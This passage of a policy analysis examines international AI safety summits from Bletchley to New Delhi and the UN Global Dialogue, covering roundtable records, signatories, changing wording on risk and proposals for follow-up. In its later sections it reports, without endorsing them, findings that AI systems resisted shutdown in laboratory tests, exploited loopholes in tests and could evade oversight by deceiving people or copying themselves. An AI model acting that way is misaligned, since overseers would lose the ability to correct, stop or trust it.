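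It also did not record who suggested a pause or how many people supported it, so the published wording could mean that one person at the table raised the idea or that most favoured it. Opinion at the site varied widely. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that protesters from Pause AI stood at the gate asking for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection AI, opposed a pause on the next generation of models but told reporters that the industry would have to consider the question very seriously within about five years.

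Participants in the fourth roundtable also used the word "existential", in their case for the danger that known frontier AI posed to democracy and rights. Their claim about the present was stronger than the third roundtable's claim about the future. But if the two roundtables met in parallel, participants in one could not ask those in the other what they meant by "existential" or what evidence the term required.

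The difference became harder to see a day later, when the UK government published its summary of the whole summit. The summary presented the fourth table's conclusion as "suggestions" that societal risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat". It listed loss of control, which the third table had treated as an open question, among the harms that participants recognised as "particularly pressing". A danger can be both uncertain and pressing, and the wider group may have been less convinced by the fourth table than its own members were. Readers cannot tell whether that happened or whether British officials chose words closer to their own priorities. The summary's list of eight ambitious proposals for later summits omits the idea of a pause but includes a rule that developers prove some models safe before releasing them.

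### What a chair's summary does to disagreement

British officials discussed the points from each roundtable with its chair and published them on behalf of the UK as summit chair, "not as a UK government policy document". The participants did not have to approve them.

This allowed the first day's points to come out the same evening, which would hardly have been possible if every delegate had had the right to correct them. No government could veto a sentence, so the UK could publish the idea of a pause, which 28 governments would have been unlikely to sign. People may also speak more frankly when nobody will quote them.

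When a summary doesn't say who held each view, readers lose most of what they need to understand a disagreement. In the final summary, "multiple participants" wanted voluntary commitments put into law, "several attendees" worried about elections, and "it was suggested" that governments should test models during training. Readers can't tell from these phrases whether companies and governments were on opposite sides, or how many people objected.

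Participants' own accounts fill some of the gaps. Margetts heard people argue for at least eight different international organisations to lead on AI, including the UN, UNESCO and the OECD. In the published points from the roundtable on international cooperation, this became a statement that the work could go ahead in "a range of multilateral fora" and that the initiatives should complement each other. The statement does not mention that delegates had wanted governments to choose a lead organisation.

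The exchanges with companies were also sharper than the official account suggests. According to the UK's summary of Donelan's roundtable, companies were making "significant progress" on safety policies but had to develop them further within months. Van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that listening to companies present their policies was "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". She said many people from governments, research institutes and campaigning groups had told the companies that this was not good enough. She also said the companies wanted more time to test models before governments regulated them, yet wanted to release the models on the grounds that only ordinary users could test them properly.

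On oversight of companies, the UK's summary softened the tone more than the substance. In *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also found clear agreement that governments and third parties should set requirements and check whether companies met them. The UK's summary included that conclusion and described company policies as only a baseline.

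Open models are a harder case. Jess Whittlestone, who attended for the think tank, told Perrigo that delegates mostly wanted to get beyond a choice between fully open and fully closed models, but disagreed about what should replace it. She thought the summit had covered too many topics to give this one enough time. McLean's roundtable concluded that scientists should discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly".

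Ciaran Martin, the former cybersecurity chief, described "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" in an account for the Blavatnik School of Government. Some people feared existential risk, optimists thought the dangers fairly mild, and "securo-pragmatists", as he called his own group, saw AI safety as a series of separate problems, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, that each needed a different response. If the securo-pragmatists were right, delegates who agreed that "AI safety" was important had not yet agreed on what to do about it. The UK summarised the disagreement as "a range of views" on priorities.

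These accounts are limited because each delegate attended only a few discussions, and people tend to remember the arguments they cared about. For example, Schaake thought the programme gave a lot of room to current harms, but noticed that delegates barely mentioned job losses.

### Who was in the room on the second day

On 2 November, Sunak met a small group of leaders and their deputies while Donelan brought other ministers together. Sunak planned one session for governments and international bodies, then another that would also include companies, academics and civil society, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023).

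The UK government lists ten developers as participants in the testing session, along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some took part remotely. Singapore's prime minister joined the leaders' session by video, according to *Better global understanding, cooperation needed for safe, ethical AI development* (2023) from EDB, the country's economic development agency.

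The UK named no academic or civil society participants in that list. The best record of them is the caption to the day's group photograph, published by Getty Images (2023). It shows ten company representatives and five guests from neither companies nor governments:

- Yoshua Bengio of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec;
- Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment;
- Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies;
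- Alondra Nelson, a social scientist and former White House science adviser;
- Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, who once ran Google.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was also in the photograph. It may leave out some attendees, so the list is a minimum. The list still suggests that companies outnumbered academics and civil society by about two to one, and that of these five only Kak led an organisation known mainly for criticising the industry.

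Kak (2023) warned the leaders and executives that building ever larger models would strengthen the few companies that control chips, cloud computing and data. Her speech, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, is public. In it, she called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". She also objected that the testing agreement Sunak had just announced would remain fragile without legislation, but by then it was too late to change the agreement.

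The UK did not mention Kak's warning about concentrated power in its statement on the testing session or in its summaries of three other roundtables that day. British ministers chaired all three, and much of the published text is about the benefits of AI. The main exception is a passage on disinformation, where "some ministers" worried about elections the following year. The UK was willing to publish the idea, since it included a similar warning about concentrated power in the first day's points from McLean's roundtable. But the official account omits that a guest put the warning directly to the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

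Even attendees could find it hard to follow what was being decided. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, told Perrigo that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room".

Poor records also caused confusion over China's participation. eNCA and other outlets reported on the day that Britain had not invited China to the second day's more sensitive discussions. The Chinese science ministry then announced that its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. Clifford later told MPs that China had joined only the ministers' meeting, which reconciles the two reports. The UK could have avoided the confusion by publishing a list of participants for each session.

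### Later formats: New Delhi and the UN

In New Delhi, civil society sessions were part of the main programme. But according to Hickok and colleagues, the organisers kept civil society out on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were there. Security may have been one reason, but company leaders could still attend, so companies had access to heads of state that civil society did not.

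Whether the groups meet together matters more than the number of sessions. A campaigner who speaks on a panel has little influence if the people who could act on the point come on a different day. Hickok and colleagues therefore propose "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. Bletchley's first day came closer to this than New Delhi did, although far fewer organisations attended Bletchley.

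The UN Global Dialogue had room for more participants but allowed less exchange between them. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* gives the programme for the second afternoon, in July 2026. Heads of delegation had 90 minutes for national statements, then governments and other groups had 90 minutes for a moderated discussion. The co-chairs began the national statements by continuing the previous day's list of speakers.

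A panel earlier in the day shows why a mixed group does not guarantee a debate. The moderator asked each panellist a different question. One, who worked with AI companies, wanted governance to help responsible AI reach users faster. Another wanted international human rights law to be the common framework and the communities at greatest risk to help set priorities. These positions could clash over, say, whether to delay a profitable product that harms a small group, but the panel ended without the panellists debating them.

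### Choosing a format

The larger the meeting, the less time people have to answer each other. At a table of 35, a 90-minute discussion gives each person about two and a half minutes. At the UN, giving each of the 163 delegations three minutes would take more than eight hours. A large meeting is useful for recording every country's position, but a disagreement over evidence needs a smaller group and time for a second and third reply. A host could divide a table of 35 into three groups, give them the same question and compare their answers. A conclusion that all three reached separately would be more convincing than a single summary.

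Mixing the groups lets a minister hear a company's claim and a critic's reply together. It works less well if delegates sort themselves by subject, with those who fear loss of control at one table and those who work on discrimination at another. People at each table may then agree easily because those most likely to object are sitting elsewhere. The host could assign some delegates to a subject outside their speciality, or bring two tables together to compare terms. Separate meetings still make sense for discussing intelligence or unreleased models, provided the host explains what they are for and who attends.

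Hosts can attribute views to groups, which is a middle option between the UN's public statements and the anonymous points from Bletchley. They could report, for instance, that most company participants opposed a proposal and most academics supported it. This protects individuals only if each group has several participants. If one campaigner is the only civil society participant, reporting that "civil society objected" identifies that person.

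Chairs influence who speaks and what goes into the summary. A minister who chairs can promise that the government will follow up, but may also have an interest in the result. On the eve of the summit, Donelan told technology executives at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing AI's opportunities. The next day she chaired the discussion of what developers should do. There is no evidence that she chaired it unfairly, and working for the government did not stop McLean, a British official, from reporting some of the frankest conclusions of the day, including that "current models are not the answer" and that AI needed off switches nobody could remove. Having two chairs from different groups would still be a sensible precaution, and each delegate could have a day to correct the record of their own view.

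### Signs that talks have become speeches

Hosts can usually tell during the meeting whether people are still discussing anything. Some warning signs are:

- speakers follow a fixed list, and nobody changes a prepared text to answer the person before;
- a moderator gives each panellist a separate question and never asks two of them to resolve a difference;
- leaders announce the result before the critics speak;
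- ministers or executives leave after their own contribution;
- officials could have written the summary from positions that the participants published beforehand.

National statements often show several of these signs and can still be useful, since a government may reveal a change of policy in one. But they are weak evidence that the groups have understood each other. Better evidence is a participant who can name what someone else said and what difference it made. For example, companies came to Bletchley to explain their voluntary policies, but when van Huffelen was asked whether the roundtables there had changed her mind about anything, she said they had made her believe governments needed to regulate as fast as they could.

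## Writing down what was agreed and following it up

The UK government published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the two-day summit, so the second day's discussions could not change it. The declaration was one of several documents from the summit, and later hosts also published separate texts for different groups. A group's influence depends partly on which of these texts need its signature.

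### Who signs what

Governments agree declarations, and companies sign voluntary commitments about their own models. Academics and civil society organisations usually sign neither.

In Seoul, governments and companies agreed separate documents over two days. Leaders agreed a declaration and an annex on safety research, ministers a longer statement, and sixteen companies the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The leaders said only that they "note" the companies' commitments, and the Paris signatories used the same verb nine months later. Diplomats often use the word to acknowledge a document without taking responsibility for it. In New Delhi, Indian and foreign developers endorsed two voluntary commitments of their own, which the Indian government announced separately from the declaration, Fortune reported.

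This separation lets governments assign companies duties that the companies have not accepted. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, governments wrote that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, but no developer signed the declaration. The UK government's statement on safety testing, published the next day, lists companies alongside governments, but it is only a chair's statement.

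Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that AI diplomacy now has many kinds of participant, but that states still make the decisions on agendas, negotiations and implementation. This describes the declarations well but the company commitments less well, because each company sets its own risk thresholds and decides how to apply them.

If the host wants a government's signature, that government can ask for changes to the text before it signs. Academics and civil society groups don't sign, so they have to persuade a government to ask for changes or refuse to sign. At the Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign a text it considered vague and unambitious, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, but dozens of countries signed it.

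Paris was also the exception to the usual division. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has eight signatories that are neither states nor international bodies. They include the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Partnership on AI, INRIA (France's public research institute for computer science) and only one AI company, Hugging Face. None of the ten developers from the Bletchley testing session signed.

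These signatures are weak evidence of influence, because an organisation can sign a finished text without having changed it. Signing may also make it harder for a campaigning group to call the statement inadequate soon afterwards.

### Counting the signatories

Sources give different totals for the same text, so it is safest to count from the published lists.

| Text | Who agreed to it | A phrase on risk | Uses of "risk" |
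|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" | 18 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | "the broad range of risks from AI" | 4 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | 22 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 57 states, 7 international bodies and 8 other organisations | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | 1 |
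| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and one UN agency | "potential security aspects" | 0 |

The UK government's list for Bletchley has 29 entries, one of which is the EU. New Zealand joined almost a year later, in October 2024. Ministers told the UK Parliament that "28 governments" had signed. Velasco and colleagues also count 28, but they include the EU and leave out the host, the UK. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) says 27 countries attended, which matches the list without the UK and the EU. One cause of the confusion is a note at the end of the Declaration saying that "countries" can include international organisations.

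The Paris list has 73 lines, but Estonia appears twice. The list contains 57 states, including the Vatican, whereas news reports at the time gave totals of about 60.

More countries joined the New Delhi Declaration after the summit. The copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

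### How the wording on risk changed

At Bletchley, governments named misuse and loss of control as risks, but in cautious terms. They wrote that substantial risks "may arise" and that countries could classify risks according to their own circumstances.

The ministers in Seoul were much more precise in their statement, which the Australian Government republished. They described two abilities that could make a model's risks severe: giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. A government can work out roughly what to test for from these descriptions, but not from the word "catastrophic".

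The ministers also planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. They had only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This was weaker than the commitment to develop shared thresholds that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported.

The Paris signatories left out misuse and loss of control, but they covered some societal questions more fully than the Bletchley governments had. They wanted to avoid market concentration, set up a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and support an observatory on AI's energy use. They presented these as priorities and opportunities for cooperation. The Paris text could therefore be more useful to a trade union than the Bletchley Declaration, but it contains almost nothing for a biosecurity researcher.

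In New Delhi, the governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but did not describe those aspects. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in their fairly short text. For most of the seven pillars, the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" a platform, charter or set of principles that somebody else prepared.

The word count agrees with a close reading of the texts, although counting words is a crude method, partly because the texts differ in length. The Seoul ministers described specific dangers in the most detail, and the New Delhi signatories described none.

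### China and the Seoul ministerial statement

China endorsed the texts from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories of the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China was also outside the smaller group of leaders who agreed the Seoul Declaration. That group had the same members as the leaders' testing session at Bletchley.

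Chinese officials seem to have attended the ministers' day in Seoul without signing, since Velasco and colleagues write that it involved all the Bletchley participants.

The Seoul texts don't give a reason, but the ministerial statement suggests some possible ones. Signatories recognised their growing role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models developed in their countries. They planned to share evaluation data through AI safety institutes, but China did not announce an equivalent body until around the time of the Paris summit. The signatories also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international human rights law. Chinese officials might have objected to any of these points, or to joining a process whose leaders' session had excluded China.

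A government may be missing from the list for reasons other than objecting to the text. Brazil and Ireland are also missing, though both had agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Ireland is unlikely to have objected to the substance, since the EU signed. Some governments may not have sent a minister with the authority to agree a text.

China, one of the two leading AI powers, did not sign the most specific statement on frontier risk in the series. It signed the other three texts, but two of them hardly mention such risks and the third is much less specific.

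### The refusals in Paris

The United Kingdom and the United States both declined to sign in Paris, for what appear to be nearly opposite reasons.

Twycross (2025), a government minister, gave the British reason in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. The UK agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross added that the UK had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

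Not everyone was convinced by the UK's explanation for refusing to sign the declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The prime minister's office denied following the Trump administration and said the decision was about Britain's national interest. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas said he thought the refusal reflected both alignment with the United States and a preference for less cautious regulation than the EU's. UKAI, a British trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners.

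Britain's behaviour a year later gives the sceptics some support. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about global governance and does not mention national security. The government may have lowered its expectations by then, or it may have found signing easier once the United States was signing too.

The United States gave no official reason, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework*. CSIS wrote that American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He wanted governments to put pro-growth policies ahead of safety.

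Britain's official objection was that the text was too thin, while the Americans apparently thought it contained too much they disagreed with. The Future of Life Institute also found it too thin and had hoped governments would refuse to sign, though almost certainly not for Vance's reasons. A missing signature shows that a government rejected the text, but not what it would have accepted instead. A host should therefore invite governments that don't sign to publish a short explanation alongside the statement.

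The two governments attracted most of the attention, but Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which were at Bletchley, are also missing from the Paris list.

### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

The American government still opposed international rules on AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the head of the US delegation told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also accused the UN Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" more than four months before its first session.

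However, the text had changed since Paris, where governments reaffirmed their commitment to the UN dialogue and scientific panel and mentioned gender equality and sustainable development. The New Delhi declaration contains none of this, and its signatories promised to respect national sovereignty. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies.

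Commercial and diplomatic interests probably helped. Kratsios used his speech to promote American chips, models and financing to the countries present. On the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains.

The American signature is therefore good evidence that the United States will still attend a summit and endorse its text, but not that it shares other governments' view of the risks, since the signatories did not state one.

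### Whether more signatures meant weaker statements

The number of countries tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the wording on risk shrank to almost nothing. There may be a trade-off between including more countries and agreeing on risk. CSIS observed that France's decision to invite more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries made consensus much harder to reach.

The lists of signatories complicate this explanation. The Seoul ministers wrote far more specifically about risk than the Bletchley governments had, with almost the same number of signatures. Of the 28 countries that had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye later endorsed the New Delhi text, so they were willing to accept weaker language, whatever the newcomers wanted. Some of the newcomers joined after the summit had ended and cannot have weakened the text.

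Two other causes seem at least as important. Hosts chose different subjects, and France and India both wanted to emphasise opportunities. American policy also changed after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. A host that wanted the United States to sign in 2026 would have found it hard to include a strong passage on risk, even with only 30 countries taking part.

A large number of endorsements can overstate how much governments have agreed to do. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Iran and Israel. Getting these governments to agree on any text about AI is an achievement, but they could agree partly because the declaration requires very little of them.

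A host could publish both a general declaration for everyone and a second document for governments willing to describe particular risks, much as ministers and leaders agreed different texts in Seoul. Others could join the second document later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration. The drawback is that a country such as China may sign only the general one, though that would at least make its position visible.

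### What becomes of the promises

The summits' record of following up is mixed. Governments did best when they gave a definite task to a particular person or institution. The scientific report had a chair, a secretariat and a deadline, and it was published. Leaders in Seoul wanted an international network for the science of AI safety. By early 2025, safety institutes or equivalent bodies from nine countries and the EU's AI Office belonged to one, according to Velasco and colleagues. The members already had staff who could continue the work between summits. Brookings reported in March 2026 that the American institute, under its new name, was still convening such a network.

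Follow-up on the risk thresholds was worse. The Seoul ministers did not name anyone to draft the proposals they hoped to have before Paris, and the Paris signatories did not mention thresholds. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks by a clear deadline, but it was outside groups such as the Midas Project that checked whether they had met it.

This is partly because no one has the job of checking. Hickok and colleagues point out that the series has no central secretariat, no set process for choosing hosts and no system for tracking promises from one summit to the next. Each host can start again with its own agenda. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi summit, and in March 2026 it was still unclear whether the United Arab Emirates would co-host.

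The Paris signatories listed several other events where they would "follow up" on their commitments, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand. Different people attend these events, and their organisers have no duty to ask about promises made in Paris.

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits. They would have relied instead on the UN and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative linked to the OECD, which would save money and avoid duplication. Velasco and colleagues defend the series on the grounds that no other forum concentrates on the most capable AI systems, but this argument has weakened as the summits have moved to other subjects.

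### Four proposed remedies

Velasco and colleagues wrote their proposals before the Paris summit. One of the main authors, Henry de Zoete, had led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, and organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop for the paper. It recommends a small permanent team, interim meetings, joint planning by hosts and the two-track structure for participants. Hickok and colleagues also argue for a standard way of handling outside contributions.

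#### Three successive hosts planning together

The past, present and next hosts would agree a shared agenda covering several summits, like the 18-month programmes that groups of three countries prepare for the Council of the European Union. Velasco and colleagues propose choosing each host two years in advance. Participants could then prepare properly, and a new host would find it harder to drop an unfinished task without explanation.

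The largest of the three countries might dominate, and all three would have less freedom to respond to new developments. Joint planning also preserves whatever direction the hosts share. The UK co-chaired the Seoul summit, where ministers developed the wording on severe risks. India co-chaired the Paris summit, then continued that summit's turn towards opportunities at its own summit in New Delhi. These cases suggest that overlapping hosts provide continuity but do not guarantee that the series will keep working on risk.

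#### A small permanent team

Velasco and colleagues would rather keep a few staff from one summit to the next, with each host adding its own, than set up a full secretariat, which would cost more and take longer to negotiate. The staff could keep records, help poorer countries prepare and ask governments what they had done about earlier promises.

Someone would still have to fund and host the permanent team. The OECD has suitable experience, but China is not a member. Any government that hosted the staff might influence them. The American position is another obstacle, since Kratsios objected specifically to "bureaucracies and centralized control". Creating a permanent team might lead the United States, the participant with the most power over frontier developers, to leave the series.

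An existing university or think tank could do part of this work by keeping a public list of every promise, with the responsible government or company, the deadline and the latest evidence of progress. The list's keeper could not compel governments or companies to answer, but the host of the next summit could put unanswered entries on the agenda.

#### Interim meetings

Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to review progress and discuss new scientific findings. The case for these meetings has grown stronger because the summits have become less frequent. The Seoul summit came less than seven months after Bletchley, but Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. Developers may release several generations of models in that time.

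More meetings put more strain on small governments and organisations. Under the proposal, only a core group would attend the interim meeting, so the others might find that the important questions had been settled before the main summit. Publishing the papers and allowing written comments would reduce this problem, though it would not give outsiders an equal say in the discussion.

#### A set procedure for outside input

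Hickok and colleagues recommend developing a standard process by learning from established internet governance meetings, such as the Internet Governance Forum. This would most help groups that lack the resources to work out a new system for every host.

Even a predictable procedure can leave outside groups without real influence. Velasco and colleagues warn that a steering committee with outside members achieves little if they are "merely token participants". Organisations with permanent policy staff would also use the procedure more effectively than a local group of warehouse workers. Hosts would therefore still need to publish replies and pay for poorer groups to take part, as with any consultation.

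All four remedies depend on governments wanting the series to last. Velasco and colleagues consider political commitment more important than any particular design, and think the early informality helped secure that commitment.

### Preparing Geneva 2027

Switzerland wants the Geneva summit to establish "stable and effective processes for international dialogue", according to NDTV's (2026) report of a speech by Albert Rösti, a Swiss government minister. This aim could lead to some of the reforms above, but the phrase does not commit Switzerland to a secretariat or a way of tracking promises.

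The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and progress for everyone, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Safety therefore returns to the stated aims, but "safe use" is a broad term that could cover a hospital's choice of software without covering whether a developer should release a dangerous model.

The meeting will take place at Palexpo, an exhibition centre, back to back with the AI for Good Global Summit. The UN's telecommunication agency runs that event each year to showcase practical uses of AI in areas such as health care and disaster response. The arrangement saves delegates a second journey and may attract people who would not travel for a diplomatic meeting. But a crowded exhibition next door could make the Geneva meeting more like the New Delhi summit, which Brookings described as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

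The second session of the UN Global Dialogue will end in New York on 4 May 2027, about seven weeks before the Geneva summit opens. The Dialogue is open to every UN member state, but Switzerland can choose whom to invite to the summit. It could therefore take up one or two disagreements from New York and give a smaller, mixed group enough time to examine the evidence. American officials may also be easier to involve in the summit, given their criticism of the Dialogue.

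Two large meetings so close together could instead produce much the same speeches twice. Attending both will also strain organisations with small budgets, and a researcher from Nairobi will need an American visa in May and a Swiss one in June.

Switzerland is well placed to ask about past summit promises because it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the texts from Paris and New Delhi. Before the summit, it could ask the other signatories what they have done about each promise and publish their replies. The risk thresholds from Seoul would be a good place to start.

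## Judging whether the understanding is shared

Governments can sign the same text and still understand the risks differently, so a list of signatories is a poor measure of shared understanding, the UK's first objective at Bletchley. It is better to check separately whether the four groups use the same terms, accept the same evidence and rank the risks alike. By the end of 2026, the international assessments and more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue provided plenty of material for these checks, although nobody had collected it for that purpose.

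### Whether the groups use the same terms

Different groups would share terms well enough, even without identical headings, if their members put the same incident in the same category or at least noticed that they were using different categories.

The term "frontier AI" has spread well beyond the British government. The World Internet Conference used it in the title of its November 2026 assessment and defined it by capability, with no fixed threshold, much as the UK had done three years earlier. But the conference applies the term more broadly, to include AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, and "embodied" systems such as robots and vehicles, if they run on frontier models.

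The two main ways of dividing up the risks differ more. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm arises, whereas the World Internet Conference sorts them by their impact. Going by the headings and definitions, some familiar cases would probably end up in these places:

| Case | International AI Safety Report 2026 | World Internet Conference report |
|---|---|---|
| A gang uses AI to run a scam | Malicious use | Misuse and criminal risks |
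| A political group floods social media with AI-written propaganda | Malicious use | Information integrity risks |
| Companies hire fewer junior staff because of AI | Systemic risks | Social cognition and structural risks |
| An AI agent escapes human control | Malfunctions | Catastrophic and existential risks |
| A model helps a novice make a biological weapon | Malicious use | Misuse and criminal risks, or catastrophic and existential risks |

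The biggest mismatch is over loss of control. A minister who had read only the first report might treat it as a severe software fault and leave it to engineers. A minister who had read only the second would see it listed with self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities as a possible threat to humanity's survival, and might call in national emergency planners. Both responses are reasonable, but the two ministries could not combine their statistics on "malfunctions" and "catastrophic risks".

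A heading can also stay the same while its contents change. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio's summary of the 2024 interim version, listed market concentration, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright under systemic risks. The 2026 edition has only two sections under that heading, on the labour market and human autonomy.

"Safety" is the least settled term. The prohibitions that civil society coalitions proposed at the UN Dialogue, summarised in CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, included biometric mass surveillance and social scoring as well as AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The UK had kept surveillance and social scoring off the agenda at Bletchley and put the biological threat near the top. The groups therefore share enough vocabulary to discuss frontier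 AI, but they may have different dangers in mind when they agree that safety comes first.

### Whether they accept the same evidence

Loss of control is a hard case for the second test because experts disagree about it so strongly. Passing the test would mean that people accept the same statements about what has happened, what may follow and what nobody knows, even if their forecasts differ.

| | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | World Internet Conference, November 2026 |
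|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities; models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | In laboratories, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down | AI is getting better at carrying out tasks on its own |
| Likely or possible | Dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release | If progress continues, agents will soon do tasks that take programmers days or weeks | The consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse |
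| Uncertain | Whether progress to 2030 will slow, continue or speed up | Whether agents will follow instructions, because no scientific guarantee exists | What conditions would trigger such a disaster |

These statements do not contradict each other, mainly because they concern different parts of the problem. The UK government reasoned in 2023 that an AI system would need both the disposition and the capability to escape control. The United Nations panel's laboratory finding is about disposition, and the reassurance from Bengio and colleagues is about capability. A sceptic can accept the panel's finding and still argue that a system that resists shutdown in an experiment may be easy to switch off elsewhere. Someone more worried can accept the reassurance but expect it to be out of date soon.

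The tone differs more than the findings. In its executive summary, the UN panel warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking" and that evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating. It does not repeat the reassurance that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. The five months between the two reports may explain part of the difference. The World Internet Conference is the most reserved and describes the risk as "insufficiently understood", but it still recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before release, thresholds set in advance, and ways for people to take over or shut a system down.

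The first two reports also both call the policy problem an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. The UN panel stresses the danger of waiting, since the evidence may come too late to use.

Some of this agreement comes from the same people writing or reviewing more than one of the texts. Two UN panel members besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University advised on the safety report and contributed to the World Internet Conference report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the World Internet Conference report, had informally reviewed the safety report.

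Agreement between scientific reports also doesn't show that the four groups accept them. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the Dialogue's opening session, António Guterres told delegates that "we have a shared base of evidence". The evidence was shared in the sense that everyone had been given a report. The panel claimed only a "broad consensus among its members", none of whom had to endorse every point, and stated that the report did not represent any government's position. The United States had refused to back the safety report five months earlier.

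Academics disagree too. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Joanna Bryson (2026), who studies AI ethics, asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". She wanted governments to state clearly that AI is an artefact and usually a product, whose makers should be legally liable. Yet the same response put human accountability for AI and control of it first among the Dialogue's tasks. Bryson and Bengio could probably agree that developers must be able to control an agent, but not that failing to do so might lead to human extinction.

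The result of the evidence test is therefore mixed. Scientists have found statements about loss of control that people on both sides can accept, which was much harder in 2023. Not all governments accept these statements, and the reports provide little direct evidence about civil society or company staff who were not reviewers.

### Which priorities the groups gave the UN

The groups share priorities if they put roughly the same risks first when they have to choose. The best recent comparison comes from the UN Dialogue's written consultation. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural and linguistic implications.

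This looks like a clear disagreement between governments and everyone else, but the question was not designed to measure one. The form, as the OECD (2026) reproduced it in its own submission, asked respondents to select at most four of these seven themes:

- safety, including security and trustworthiness;
- capacity-building;
- AI's wider implications, for example for the economy, ethics, culture and language;
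- interoperability, meaning rules that work together across borders;
- human rights;
- transparency, together with accountability and oversight by people;
- openness of software, data and models.

Respondents did not have to rank the themes, so a theme that "ranked first" was presumably the one that most members of a group had ticked, which may not be the one they cared about most. Respondents could also tick both safety and capacity-building instead of choosing between them, as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, did in CCIA (2026). It also ticked AI's wider implications and interoperability, which used up its four choices and left none for human rights or transparency.

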